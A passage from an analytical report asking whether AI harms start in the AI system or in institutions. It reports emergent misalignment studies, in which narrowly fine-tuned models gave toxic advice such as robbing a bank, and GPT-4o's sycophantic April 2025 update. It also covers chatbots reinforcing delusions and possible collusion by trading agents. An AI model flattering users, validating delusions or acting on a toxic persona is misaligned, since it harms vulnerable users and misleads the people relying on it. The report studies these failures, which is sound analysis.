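A coder who works through the replacement questions labels a harm "AI-specific" by ruling out institutional causes. This is risky when records are poor, because she can easily miss an institutional cause that nobody wrote down. She can be more confident if there is also positive evidence that the harm started in the AI system. Four signs provide such evidence, but each can also have other causes.

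| Sign | Where to look | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ordered or wanted the behaviour | Instructions, targets and internal messages from before the harm | An ordinary software fault, such as Horizon's false shortfalls |
| A person or older program with the same instructions would not have produced it | The same cases, given to staff and to the old software | A comparison with unusually careful staff |
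| It recurs in organisations with different incentives | Similar models at a charity, a public agency and a company | A rule that all of them happen to share |
| A change in training makes it appear or disappear while the organisation stays the same | Two versions of the model, run on the same cases | Retraining that overrides a bad policy |

The layout fault at the invented insurer could show all four signs. The 7,000 refusals under the company's rule could show only the last, since engineers could stop them by retraining the model to approve incomplete files. A successful technical fix is therefore weak evidence on its own that the AI caused the harm. A missing sign doesn't always rule the AI out as the cause, since a fault can't recur elsewhere if only one organisation uses the model.

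### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best laboratory evidence concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning well-behaved language models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. In each of the roughly 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant supplied code with a security hole. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming.

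*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise in two control groups, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code presented as educational. So neither fine-tuning in general nor exposure to insecure code was enough to produce it. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples gave people insecure code without a legitimate reason.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on two OpenAI models and two Qwen models. They asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

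| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code | Insecure minus secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | −51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | −28.0 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | −30.0 |

Qwen3's score fell by 32.1 points after training on insecure code. It also fell by 11 points in the control, which used secure code, so about a third of the first drop may have been a side effect of fine-tuning. None of the models lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply broken down.

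Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code.

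They also looked for the cause inside the model and found patterns of internal activity that became stronger after the bad training, one of which resembled a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar with four openly available models and induced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the same patterns, they found stories about villains and domination. Models appear to learn to imitate such characters from human writing, and narrow bad training seems to make the imitation more likely.

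Other results suggest caution about the size of the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in one Qwen model and found an apparent cure in 40 examples of good advice. But the good answers in the data were longer than the bad ones, and the rapid cure largely disappeared once the two were similar in length. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. Only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18% (±8 points).

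Rates from different experiments are also hard to compare. Rao and colleagues counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30. Ten coherent answers that average 60 could have a misalignment rate of 0%, if all ten score 60, or 40%, if six score 90 and four score 15. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data, found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

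Even so, emergent misalignment shows the four signs more clearly than any other example here. The researchers trained the models to give bad code or bad advice, not to be malicious in general. A programmer whose employer tells her to write insecure code may become cynical, but she is unlikely to start recommending bank robbery to strangers. An older program would only have produced the code. Both university researchers and OpenAI have found the effect, and it occurs in models from different developers. Researchers can produce or remove it by changing the training data.

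This shows that the mechanism exists, but not that it has hurt anyone. In ordinary business use, harm would most likely arise if a company fine-tuned a chatbot on its own archive of poor advice. Wang and colleagues found that natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. If such a chatbot hurt a customer, the company's failure to check the archive would be part of the cause.

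### Many organisations, one mistake

Models from different companies also make many of the same ordinary mistakes. Average error rates don't show this. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent job candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two, those candidates get no offers, but if each rejects a different two, every candidate gets at least two offers.

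In one test of recognising spoken commands, three commercial systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7% (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472) expected if their errors were independent.

Models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard, so researchers can check whether the models also choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

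Two 2026 papers also found that language models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Adding more models to a panel therefore gives less protection than those correlations suggest.

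Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the 0.77 correlation may therefore reflect forecasts close to 50% rather than shared misconceptions.

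Human clerks would be less likely to make the same mistakes because they learned the job from different people, remember different cases and get tired at different times. Suppose 1,000 patients have valid claims, and any one clerk misreads 10% of the claims. If three clerks at different insurers make mistakes independently, all three refuse only one patient on average (1,000 × 0.1³). If the insurers instead use copies of a model that misreads the same 100 claims, all three refuse the same 100 patients. Each insurer's error rate is still 10%, so auditing its own decisions wouldn't reveal anything unusual. Comparing its model with a competitor's wouldn't help either, because both would make the same mistakes.

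Buying a different company's model may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ:

shared mistakes = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. In the experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' internal activity, shared mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

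People can also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' results on a set of skin images were even more alike than the models' results. Officials who follow the same bad rule will also make the same mistake, as those who averaged incomes in Australia did. So an auditor who finds the same error at ten insurers should ask clerks from several of them to judge the disputed files without the company rules. If most clerks approve the files, or disagree about which to refuse, the shared refusals probably depend on the models.

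Shared errors can also be mistaken for shared good judgment. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had selected applicants independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the shared rejections were correct.

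Where there is a real error, it starts in the models, but people lose a second chance elsewhere only when many organisations buy similar models. This does not fit neatly into the category of joint harm, because each organisation may have bought the most accurate product available and checked it properly.

### Chatbots that reinforce delusions or self-harm

The evidence about chatbots and mental illness is more disputed, partly because it covers two claims. The first is that chatbots sometimes agree with delusions or respond dangerously to suicidal users. The second is that these responses cause or worsen mental illness. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

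OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures don't measure the chatbot's effect on users' condition. Some people become psychotic or suicidal without ever using a chatbot, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for them.

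The same publication has better evidence about the chatbot's behaviour. In more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and a retrained version did so 92% of the time. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. The users' side of the test stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the model. This is strong evidence that training affects whether a chatbot goes along with a delusion.

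The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the tests focused on cases that existing models handled poorly. A new model would probably do better on these cases even if it were no better overall, just as students who failed one exam tend to improve on the next. Clinicians who compared the retrained model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller gain, with 39% fewer undesirable responses about severe mental illness.

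Other companies' chatbots have the same problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study in which researchers simulated users with growing delusions and found that different chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees. This is only weak evidence that the problem recurs under different incentives, because most chatbot companies want people to enjoy using their products. A similar result from a chatbot that a public health service had trained for its own patients would be stronger evidence.

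One test of whether a harm originates in an AI system is whether a person or an older technology would have done the same. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary, points out that patients have long believed that radio and television were sending them messages, and sees chatbots as a continuation of this pattern. But it also says that chatbots are new in that they reply fluently and can seem personal. A television cannot agree that the neighbours are spies and then suggest how they do it, though a friend could. A competent therapist would support the patient while gently questioning the belief, which the commentary says chatbots often fail to do because their training rewards user satisfaction.

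We don't yet know whether chatbots cause psychosis. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study of the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. AI-related psychosis was rare among them, and 61% of the cases were people in their first episode of psychosis (Dolan, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, 2026). That could mean that chatbots help to start some episodes, or that people who are becoming ill turn to chatbots before they understand what is happening to them. These explanations are hard to distinguish using medical records, which also miss patients who never mentioned a chatbot.

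*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of chat logs in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional beliefs. The logs document what the chatbots said, but they are poor evidence of how often chatbots harm people, because the users were already delusional. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

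The most plausible account of AI psychosis involves several causes. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and invent facts. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, the doctors did not consider the chatbot the primary cause of the illness but thought it had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment. Drug use and illness are not an organisation's rules, incentives or staff, so their combination with a chatbot's behaviour is not in itself a joint harm. It would become one if the chatbot's agreement did damage only because the company had left out a safeguard.

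Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI make roughly that accusation, and the courts have yet to rule on it. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards let ChatGPT deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs and alleges negligence, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

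In the same week, eight American states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states coordinated their complaints, share the same counsel and use large identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent pieces of evidence. Court cases may still eventually produce the best evidence, because they can force a company to disclose chat logs and internal messages from before the harm.

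### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can train a chatbot to be too agreeable without meaning to. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

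OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Link in the chain | Where it belongs |
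|---|---|
| OpenAI adds users' ratings to the reward | Company |
| Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them | Users |
| Training turns those ratings into a general habit of agreeing, even with anger and impulsive plans | System |
| Several changes that looked beneficial separately may combine to make the habit stronger | System, though the company chose the combination |
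| No test before release measures sycophancy | Company |
| Some expert testers feel that something is slightly off, but OpenAI releases the model because trial users like it | Company |

The third link is the strongest reason to say that the behaviour originated in the system. OpenAI had not asked for sycophancy, which its published guidelines for its models discouraged. The company and its users were still the same when it restored the old version, which points to training as the source of the change. But the old version also lacked the other changes in the update. To find out how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with only the ratings removed. It reports no such test in its post and describes its explanation as an early assessment.

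Comparing the model with a person gives a less clear answer. A waiter may flatter customers for tips, and managers have long known that staff can chase good ratings instead of doing a good job. In this respect, the update amplified an old incentive problem. But a waiter can still decide that a distressed customer's need for honesty matters more than the tip. Older programs, such as video recommenders, could also learn to please people, but they could not have written a personal reply endorsing someone's impulsive plan.

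The release process failed for a related reason. In the final trial, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. User approval had helped to cause the fault, so a test based on user approval was unlikely to reveal it. The expert testers, who were a more independent check, had doubts about the model, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

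Any harm from the update therefore probably came from both the model's sycophancy and the company's failure to test for it. A good test would have caught the behaviour before it reached users, and the lack of one would have done no damage that week if the model had not been sycophantic. OpenAI did not report how many people were harmed, so this conclusion covers how the fault reached users, not how much damage it did. It also relies on OpenAI's own account, although the company blamed its management decisions as well as the training.

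### The objection that every AI fault is institutional

One could object that the company is responsible for the whole chain of events. People at OpenAI chose the reward signals, the tests and the release date, and a company with strong competitors has reasons to release quickly. On this view, calling any part of the fault "AI-specific" helps the company present its own decisions as accidents.

The objection is right that a company is responsible for faults it should have found in its product, wherever they started. However, the objection doesn't explain why the fault took the form it did. Competitive pressure can explain why OpenAI released a model before testing it for sycophancy, but the same pressure could have produced a model that was rude, slow or bad at arithmetic.

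The objection is harder to apply to emergent misalignment. Researchers at the University of Bonn had no product to release or customers to win, yet their models still became misaligned. Commercial pressure therefore cannot be a necessary cause of the behaviour, though it may well be why the behaviour reaches the public.

A harm can originate in an AI system even when an institution's mistakes let it reach users, just as a drug's side effect comes from its chemistry even though the company may have hurried the trials. Regulators need to know about the hurried trials to prevent the next failure, but chemists can't make a safer drug without understanding what in its chemistry causes the side effect. Calling the side effect "institutional" would be true in a sense, but it wouldn't help them find the cause. Similarly, a better release process would have stopped the April update from reaching users,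 but engineers would still have needed to find out how to use people's ratings without teaching a model to flatter them.

The distinction between where a behaviour starts and why a company releases it stops being useful in some cases, such as when the company chooses a training goal because of the behaviour it produces. If managers know that rewarding long conversations makes a chatbot flatter lonely people, and they reward long conversations anyway, the reward is as much a company policy as the insurer's rule on incomplete files, even though they expressed it as a number in a training program instead of a memo to staff.

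The distinction also matters less to someone seeking compensation. If a company should have tested its chatbot and didn't, a person the chatbot harmed may have a good claim without proving which part of the training went wrong.

A harm that originates in the AI system can become an institutional one if the organisation learns of the fault and leaves it in place. OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model on 25 April, but by 27 April it knew that it had one. If it had kept the update because users liked it, later harm would have resulted from that decision, even though the model's behaviour had not changed. An investigator should therefore establish when the organisation learned of a fault and count the harm before and after that date separately. If the insurer discovers the layout fault at the end of March and keeps using the model through December, about 500 of the year's 2,000 refusals occurred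 before anyone knew of the fault, and the other 1,500 occurred after the insurer chose not to fix it.

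## Testing whether speed alone creates a new kind of risk

An AI system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Some people draw the weak conclusion that a fast system does more harm than a slow one before somebody corrects it, while others draw the strong conclusion that speed produces events a slower system could not. If only the weak claim is true, speed makes familiar harms larger without changing their causes. If the strong claim is true, speed could create a new danger even where an investigator found nothing wrong with an organisation's rules or software.

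### Harm before correction

*Correction time* is the time from the first wrong action to the moment somebody notices and stops it. If a system makes mistakes at a steady rate:

harm before correction = wrong actions per week × correction time in weeks

A system 50 times as fast does 50 times the harm only if its mistakes take the same amount of time to correct, but a fast system's mistakes often show up sooner.

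Suppose complaints about a fault reach an agency's managers only after it has produced 500 wrong decisions, and the managers then need four weeks to investigate and stop it.

| | 20 wrong decisions a week | 1,000 wrong decisions a week |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 25 weeks | Half a week |
| Time to stop | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Wrong decisions before anyone notices | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions while stopping | 80 | 4,000 |
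| Total | 580 | 4,500 |

The second system is 50 times as fast but does less than eight times the harm. Managers notice its fault more than five months earlier, but stopping it still takes four weeks, and all 3,920 extra wrong decisions come from that delay. To bring the total down to the first system's 580, they would have to stop the fast system within about 13 hours of noticing the fault. A manager who buys faster software and keeps the old four-week procedure has therefore caused much of the extra harm.

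The result changes if the agency finds faults only on a fixed schedule, such as through an audit every 13 weeks. If a fault starts just after an audit, both systems run with it for 17 weeks. The slow system makes 340 wrong decisions in that time and the fast one makes 17,000, so the harm rises 50-fold.

It also matters whether the agency can undo the harm. Suppose each wrong decision stops one person's benefit, and that person can manage for six weeks before losing their home. Detection again takes 500 wrong decisions, and the agency pays everyone what it owes as soon as it stops the fault. The slow system runs for 29 weeks before the agency stops it, so the money arrives in time for only the last 120 people, and the other 460 lose their homes. The fast system runs for four and a half weeks, so nobody loses their home. Speed can therefore reduce lasting harm if a slower fault would have gone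 unnoticed for months. But if each wrong decision did its damage immediately, the fast system would be much worse, harming 4,500 people instead of 580.

The simple relation fails when each action provokes others, because the rate is no longer steady. Suppose each sale of a share frightens other investors into making 1.2 more sales on average. The tenth round of sales then contains about six for each original one (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), and the sixtieth contains about 56,000. People have two months to step in before the sixtieth round if each round takes a day, but only a minute if each takes a second. If each sale instead provokes only 0.8 more on average, the chain dies out after about five sales in total, however fast the rounds are. Whether the chain grows therefore depends on how many further sales each sale provokes, while speed affects how far a growing chain gets before someone stops it.

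The strong claim is most plausible for chains like this, so financial markets are a good place to test it. Computers have traded there for decades, and officials have investigated the worst failures in detail.

### October 1987, a crash over several days

In October 1987, American share prices fell by almost a third in four trading days, and shareholders lost about $1 trillion. On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, concluded that bad trade figures and a proposed tax law started the decline, and that the first falls then set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by institutions that used portfolio insurance.

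*Portfolio insurance* was a strategy in which investors used a computer model to reduce their shareholdings as prices fell. This limits one investor's losses, but if many investors do it, their sales push prices down, which triggers more sales. Other traders sold early because they expected these sales.

This automation was slow by later standards. Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that portfolio insurers ran their models only periodically and then traded in batches. On 19 October, the New York Stock Exchange reported some trades more than an hour late, so investors didn't know whether their orders had gone through. The delays probably worsened the crash, because uncertain investors tended to sell.

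Officials disagreed about how much the models had contributed. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of futures sales on 19 October, excluding sales by professional market makers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, thought that the insurers' sales had been unusually fast and concentrated and may have discouraged buyers. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), disputed the "cascade" theory, which held that these sales and other automated trades had combined to drive prices down in a spiral. It argued that the theory described at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, which was a result of the general fall in prices, not its cause.

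The 1987 crash therefore can't prove that automated selling does great damage, but it does show that a very large crash can happen in a market where information takes an hour to arrive. Shares fell about as far in 1929, when no computers were trading them. The Task Force noted that the Dow fell by 12.8% on 28 October 1929 and by 11.7% the next day. The combined fall was 23%, about the same as on 19 October 1987.

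### 6 May 2010, a crash over several minutes

The "flash crash" of 2010 was much faster. It began in the market for E-mini contracts, futures that let investors bet on the S&P 500 share index or protect themselves against a fall in it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the two market regulators' official report, which gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
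|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| By 2:45 p.m. | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts, and prices are falling fast |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the exchange automatically pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and prices stabilise and soon begin to recover |
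| 3:08 p.m. | The price of the contracts is almost back to where it was before the fall |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule makes sense only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900. If high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, then pass the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, although no new investor wants to buy. Something like this seems to have happened. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites the official finding that, shortly before the pause, these traders traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

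Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while those increasing theirs bought about 50,000, FOW reports. Other traders had to buy the remaining 30,000. Kirilenko and colleagues found that intermediaries, including high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. Much of the selling pressure passed to the stock market through traders who bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares.

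Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders kept to the same pattern of trading during the Flash Crash as on the three previous days, even though the market faced an unusually large order. In a presentation of this work, they said that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash".

This crash gives the strong claim some support. In its first 13 minutes, the fund's program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute. If the fund had spread the sale of its 75,000 contracts over a full trading day, it would have sold about 190 a minute, and new buyers would have had hours to arrive. The sale could therefore have been harmless at that pace. The market also collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes, which would have been impossible in 1987, when it could take longer than that to learn whether a trade had gone through.

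### Knight Capital, 45 minutes in 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that this function used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function afterwards.

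On 1 August 2012, a signal meant for the new code activated the old function. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders indefinitely, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades at nearly 1,500 a second.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as trading began, and they looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers fail in the same way as the eighth. As in the agency example, most of the harm happened while people were trying to stop the system.

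Knight's loss is good evidence for the weak claim. The SEC wrote that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". It also listed the missing controls, including a second technician who could have noticed the eighth server. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly trading on test data, and it had fixed only that problem.

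A loss this large required the old code, the missing controls and the speed. At one trade a minute, the same fault would have caused 45 unwanted trades in the same 45 minutes.

### Tight coupling

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explains his general theory of accidents that spread before anyone can intervene. In this theory, two properties make a system vulnerable. One is *tight coupling*, which means that the system has little slack. Its steps can't wait, their order can't change, and there is only one way to reach the goal, so a failure in one part quickly brings down others. A university is loosely coupled because someone else can teach an absent teacher's class. The other property is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways its designers didn't foresee. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, since the cause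 of a failure is easy to understand.

Perrow argues that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody anticipated, and the damage will spread before the operators understand it. He calls this a *system accident* and says it can happen even when nobody did anything seriously wrong. He distinguishes it from the far more common accidents in which a component fails and better management could have prevented the harm.

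By this standard, Knight's loss was an ordinary accident, because a simple check could have prevented it. The flash crash was closer to a system accident. The selling program, the high-frequency traders and the traders linking the two markets all seem to have acted as intended, and the crash came from their combination. But someone at the fund company had chosen to sell without regard to price.

A system is tightly coupled when one event causes the next faster than people can respond, or, in the words of one *Book Review* of Perrow's work, on "the scale of human thinking times". A pocket calculator is extremely fast but not tightly coupled, because its mistakes have no effect until a person uses the answer.

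Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, disagree with Perrow that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They say that he considered only one remedy, adding backup parts, which makes a system more complex, and that engineers can instead loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Perrow also cites air traffic control as a system that became less tightly coupled, but he stresses that slack costs money and that competition pushes companies to run their systems faster. Both arguments suggest that a lack of slack is often an organisation's decision, so some of the harm that people attribute to speed has an institutional cause.

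None of this required modern AI. The fund's program followed a rule about percentages, and Knight's system ran code that was at least nine years old. A coder asking whether older software would have caused the same harm would have to answer yes, because it did. Speed is a property of automation, including the automation in Robodebt, and does not by itself make a risk specific to AI. The strong claim may still be true in a limited form, since an event can become possible once actions outpace the response to them, but that is true of automation in general.

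### What modern AI may speed up

Older automation was fast only at tasks that somebody could write down as rules. A fund's trading program could sell thousands of contracts a minute, but a person had to decide that the fund should sell. Modern AI can also read a company's accounts, judge what they mean and choose a response. This removes the time people took to decide, and that delay was often an unintended safeguard.

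Suppose 20 funds each own $50 million of shares in one company, which publishes a confusing report. Their analysts all misread it as bad news, but they finish reading at different times over the next four hours. The funds therefore sell about $4 million of shares a minute, and some may cancel their sales when the company clarifies the report. If AI agents make the same misreading within ten seconds, all $1 billion of shares reaches the market almost at once. Only the reading and judging is faster, not the funds' trading programs, and the effect is much larger because the agents finish at nearly the same time.

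Financial authorities warned about this combination several times in 2026. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that they might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, was concerned that traders might rely on a few models trained on overlapping data.

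Reacting in unison is an old problem, since portfolio insurers did it in 1987 with much simpler models. It would be new for AI agents to react in unison on matters of judgement, where human analysts would usually have disagreed or at least taken different amounts of time to reach a conclusion. This is plausible because language models share errors.

Barr also warned that AI agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than the bank could respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Suppose a bank has $10 billion in cash and can raise another $5 billion a day by selling assets. If customers withdraw $30 billion over five days, the bank can pay them all, because it has $35 billion available over that period. If their agents withdraw the same $30 billion in one morning, the bank is $20 billion short. In this example, speed decides whether the bank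 fails, as the strong claim says. But bank runs happened long before computers, and a banking app that let customers set a simple withdrawal rule could have the same effect. AI would make a difference if it led people to delegate a decision they would never have reduced to a rule.

A different concern is that trading agents could collude. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, raised this possibility in November, along with greater volatility and a threat to the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Human traders also collude, but they normally have to agree to do it. If agents learned to keep prices high without being told to, that would suggest the harm started in the AI system. Speed would matter little, because agents that traded once a day might learn the same thing.

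The three market failures above are better evidence than these warnings about what agents could do, because the failures happened. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in autumn 2026 that most current uses of AI in finance involve limited autonomy, but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). The warnings may therefore become testable fairly soon.

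### Slowing a system down as a causal test

After the 1987 crash, exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, rules that pause trading when prices fall rapidly, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. Circuit breakers are mainly a safeguard, but they also serve as a rough but-for test, because a pause slows the market while leaving the traders, their programs and their reasons for selling in place. If slowing the system removes the harm, speed was necessary for that harm in those circumstances, though it may not have been sufficient.

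The five-second trading pause during the 2010 crash is the best example of such a test. Prices were collapsing before the pause and recovered after it, which suggests that uninterrupted trading was necessary for the fall to continue. The evidence that speed was not enough to cause the crash is stronger. After the pause, computers could trade as fast as before, and the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, but prices rose. High-frequency traders had also traded the same way on the previous three days without a crash. So the crash must have needed something besides speed, probably the shortage of buyers.

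However, the pause also changed how the exchange set the price. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that during those five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does at the start of each day. The auction may have helped as much as the delay did. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably worked by letting orders accumulate rather than by giving people time to intervene.

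The stock market is an imperfect comparison. No market-wide circuit breaker tripped there that day, according to the official findings quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. While the futures recovered, some individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. This evidence supports the view that the pause helped, but CME was praising its own safeguard, and the two markets differed in other ways.

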